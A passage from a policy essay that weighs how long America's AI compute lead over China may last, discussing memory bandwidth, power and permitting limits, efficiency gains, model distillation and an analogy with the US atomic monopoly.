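Memory bandwidth improves more slowly than processing speed, so it should be easier for China to catch up on. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips doubles only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Good Chinese memory would help most with running models (inference), because a chip generating an answer often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. China could therefore narrow the gap in inference some years before it narrows the gap in training.

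China has enough money for this. Its government announced a $295 billion spending plan for AI infrastructure in 2026, according to CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*. But money helps less when low yields in a difficult manufacturing process limit output. On the evidence available in December 2026, the slow path looks more likely through 2027, but later years are much harder to predict.

### Power and permits in the United States

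The United States could also lose ground if it runs out of sites with enough power for its chips. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have only a "narrow window" to pull ahead. They say the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of US GDP, but they call the American lead fragile because grid limits, permitting rules and political opposition are all becoming tighter constraints.

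A rough calculation shows why electricity is a problem. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the 12.8 million H100-equivalents in the United States at the end of 2025 would need about 18 gigawatts. The trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues report imply that the computing power per watt of Nvidia's chips grows about 1.55-fold a year. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, electricity use would grow 1.6-fold a year, reaching about 190 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or around 15% of today's US generating capacity.

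China's 540 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025 is nearly three times that, though solar and wind produce well below their full capacity on average. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* concludes that the United States has more power for data centers now but that China may be better placed to expand. An August 2026 comparison by Rhodium Group also shows China leading in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate chips and cloud computing.

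Building a power plant or a transmission line in the United States takes years and needs many approvals. CNAS (2025) warned that permitting and regulation could keep the country from meeting data centers' energy demand. The politics have since become harder. Democrats won Congress in November 2026 amid what Rhodium Group calls a growing backlash against data centers. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency that month, contrasted America's "lawyerly society" with China's "engineering state" and argued that Americans would have to settle their fears about AI to pull further ahead.

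If these limits held American compute growth to 2-fold a year while China's compute kept growing 2.5-fold, a lead of 7.2 to 1 would fall to 3.7 to 1 in three years. That proportional drop is nearly as large as the one in Rhodium Group's enforcement scenario with fast Chinese production.

If a power shortage keeps an American company from getting a grid connection in Virginia, the company can build in Norway or the Gulf, and Nvidia can sell to other buyers. The shortage doesn't give China any chips, so as long as the export controls held, the lead would mostly survive when measured by who owns the chips, though it would shrink when measured by where they are. Washington would lose some control over the compute, because a foreign government can more easily tax, regulate or seize a data center on its own territory.

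### Why a given ability gets cheaper

The other threat to the lead is that China may need fewer chips, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a CNAS paper (Scharre, 2024), estimated that better methods halve the compute needed every eight to nine months, a saving of about 2.7-fold each year and roughly 130-fold over five years. Better chips accounted for the rest of the thousandfold fall in cost mentioned earlier. These rates are from early 2024 and may well be out of date, especially now that AI does some of the research.

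Washington can keep a frontier model out of reach for a while by limiting chips, but it would have to tighten the limit every year to keep the same ability out of reach. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took about ten times the computing power that the November 2026 rule lets an overseas data center rent to a Chinese company without a license. Three years of progress at Scharre's rate would cut the computing power needed to train an equally capable model about 19-fold, to roughly half the rule's threshold.

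Scharre expected that by 2027 a developer limited to older chips would pay about ten times as much for training. If better methods cut training costs 2.7-fold each year, they would make up that difference in about 2.3 years, which fits his forecast that such developers would be two to three years behind.

Chinese labs have done much better than that forecast, lagging by four to seven months in 2026. One reason is that the forecast assumed fully effective controls, but Chinese labs used smuggled chips, rented chips and weakened Nvidia chips they could buy legally. Another is that Chinese researchers were good at saving compute. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used several new methods that reduced the compute needed to train and run it. Its success led some analysts to argue that efficiency had undercut the whole case for chip controls, an argument Rhodium Group described in early 2025.

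Supporters of the controls reply that a lab's capabilities depend roughly on its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A method that DeepSeek publishes is available to every lab, so it leaves a 3.5-to-1 advantage in chips unchanged. To catch up, a Chinese lab would need methods 3.5 times as efficient as its American rival's, which is about 15 months of progress at Scharre's rate, and it would have to keep them secret. American labs publish less than Chinese ones, so secrecy favors the American labs.

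This reply is right about who has the best model, but some abilities matter once a model reaches a fixed level, even if other models are better. Suppose an AI that can break into power stations needs 3.5 times more compute than a Chinese lab has. With no new chips, the lab could train one 15 months later. American labs would have something better by then, but an undefended power station would still be vulnerable. For dangers like this, a compute lead provides a delay, and its value depends on what defenders do with the time.

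The supporters' argument is stronger for running models. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a day's AI work by three-quarters, both countries can run four times as many AI workers, and the ratio between them stays the same. Cheaper AI also tends to increase demand, because companies start using it for jobs where it was previously too expensive. The lead in AI work should therefore last about as long as the lead in chips.

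### Copying American models

Distillation spreads results even faster than published research does, and it is cheap. A million 5,000-word answers from a stronger model come to about 7 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost about $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model.

American companies ban distillation in their terms of use and block customers in China. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs get around the blocks with thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own data pipelines.

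A lab that distills another lab's model still needs a good base model and enough chips to train it, so Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would also make distillation less effective. A lab can also distill only the models it can access. If American labs keep their best systems for their own research for longer, Chinese labs will be copying older models. Stealing a model's parameters would get around this limit, so the length of the lead depends heavily on the American labs' security.

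Washington and the labs began to act against distillation in 2026. The White House published a memo on it, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill. If the gap between US and Chinese models now widens, as Ahmed thinks possible, that will suggest distillation was hiding much of the effect of China's chip shortage. But the new rule on rented chips came into force at about the same time, so it won't be easy to separate the effects of the two.

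Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how close Chinese labs could get before these measures. The company called it comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable. McGuire disputed this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments, but agreed that it was probably China's most capable model. Moonshot then let anyone download it, and a lead of a few months can matter very little to a customer who can get a model nearly as good for free.

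### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has had a technological lead of this importance before. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The longest compute lead in Rhodium Group's scenarios, about three years, is shorter than the atomic lead, and the American lead in models is about a tenth as long.

American officials had expected the monopoly to last longer. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years, partly because he thought it lacked good uranium ore. From 1944 the United States and Britain secretly tried to buy as much of the world's uranium as they could, which is the closest parallel to today's chip controls. But the Soviet Union found over 100 tons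 of uranium compounds in defeated Germany and then mined more in Eastern Europe and Central Asia.

Spies, including the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was essentially a copy of it. Historians usually estimate that this saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It still had to build the reactors and factories itself, just as a Chinese lab that stole a model's parameters would still need chips to run it.

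The US nuclear monopoly brought less power than many Americans had hoped. Starting in 1948, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, even though only the United States had the bomb. The United States had only around 50 bombs, and President Truman did not want to use them.

The American lead in nuclear warheads lasted much longer than the American monopoly on them. In 1962 the United States had nearly eight times as many as the Soviet Union, a ratio close to its compute advantage over China today, and the Soviet Union didn't overtake it until the late 1970s. But a few dozen Soviet warheads that could reach American cities were enough to make Washington cautious during the Cuban missile crisis.

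A lead in AI chips could stay valuable for years after China had matched any particular American model, because even the last chips added do useful work every day. This makes chips different from nuclear warheads, which are useful mainly as a threat, so the thousandth adds little to the first hundred.
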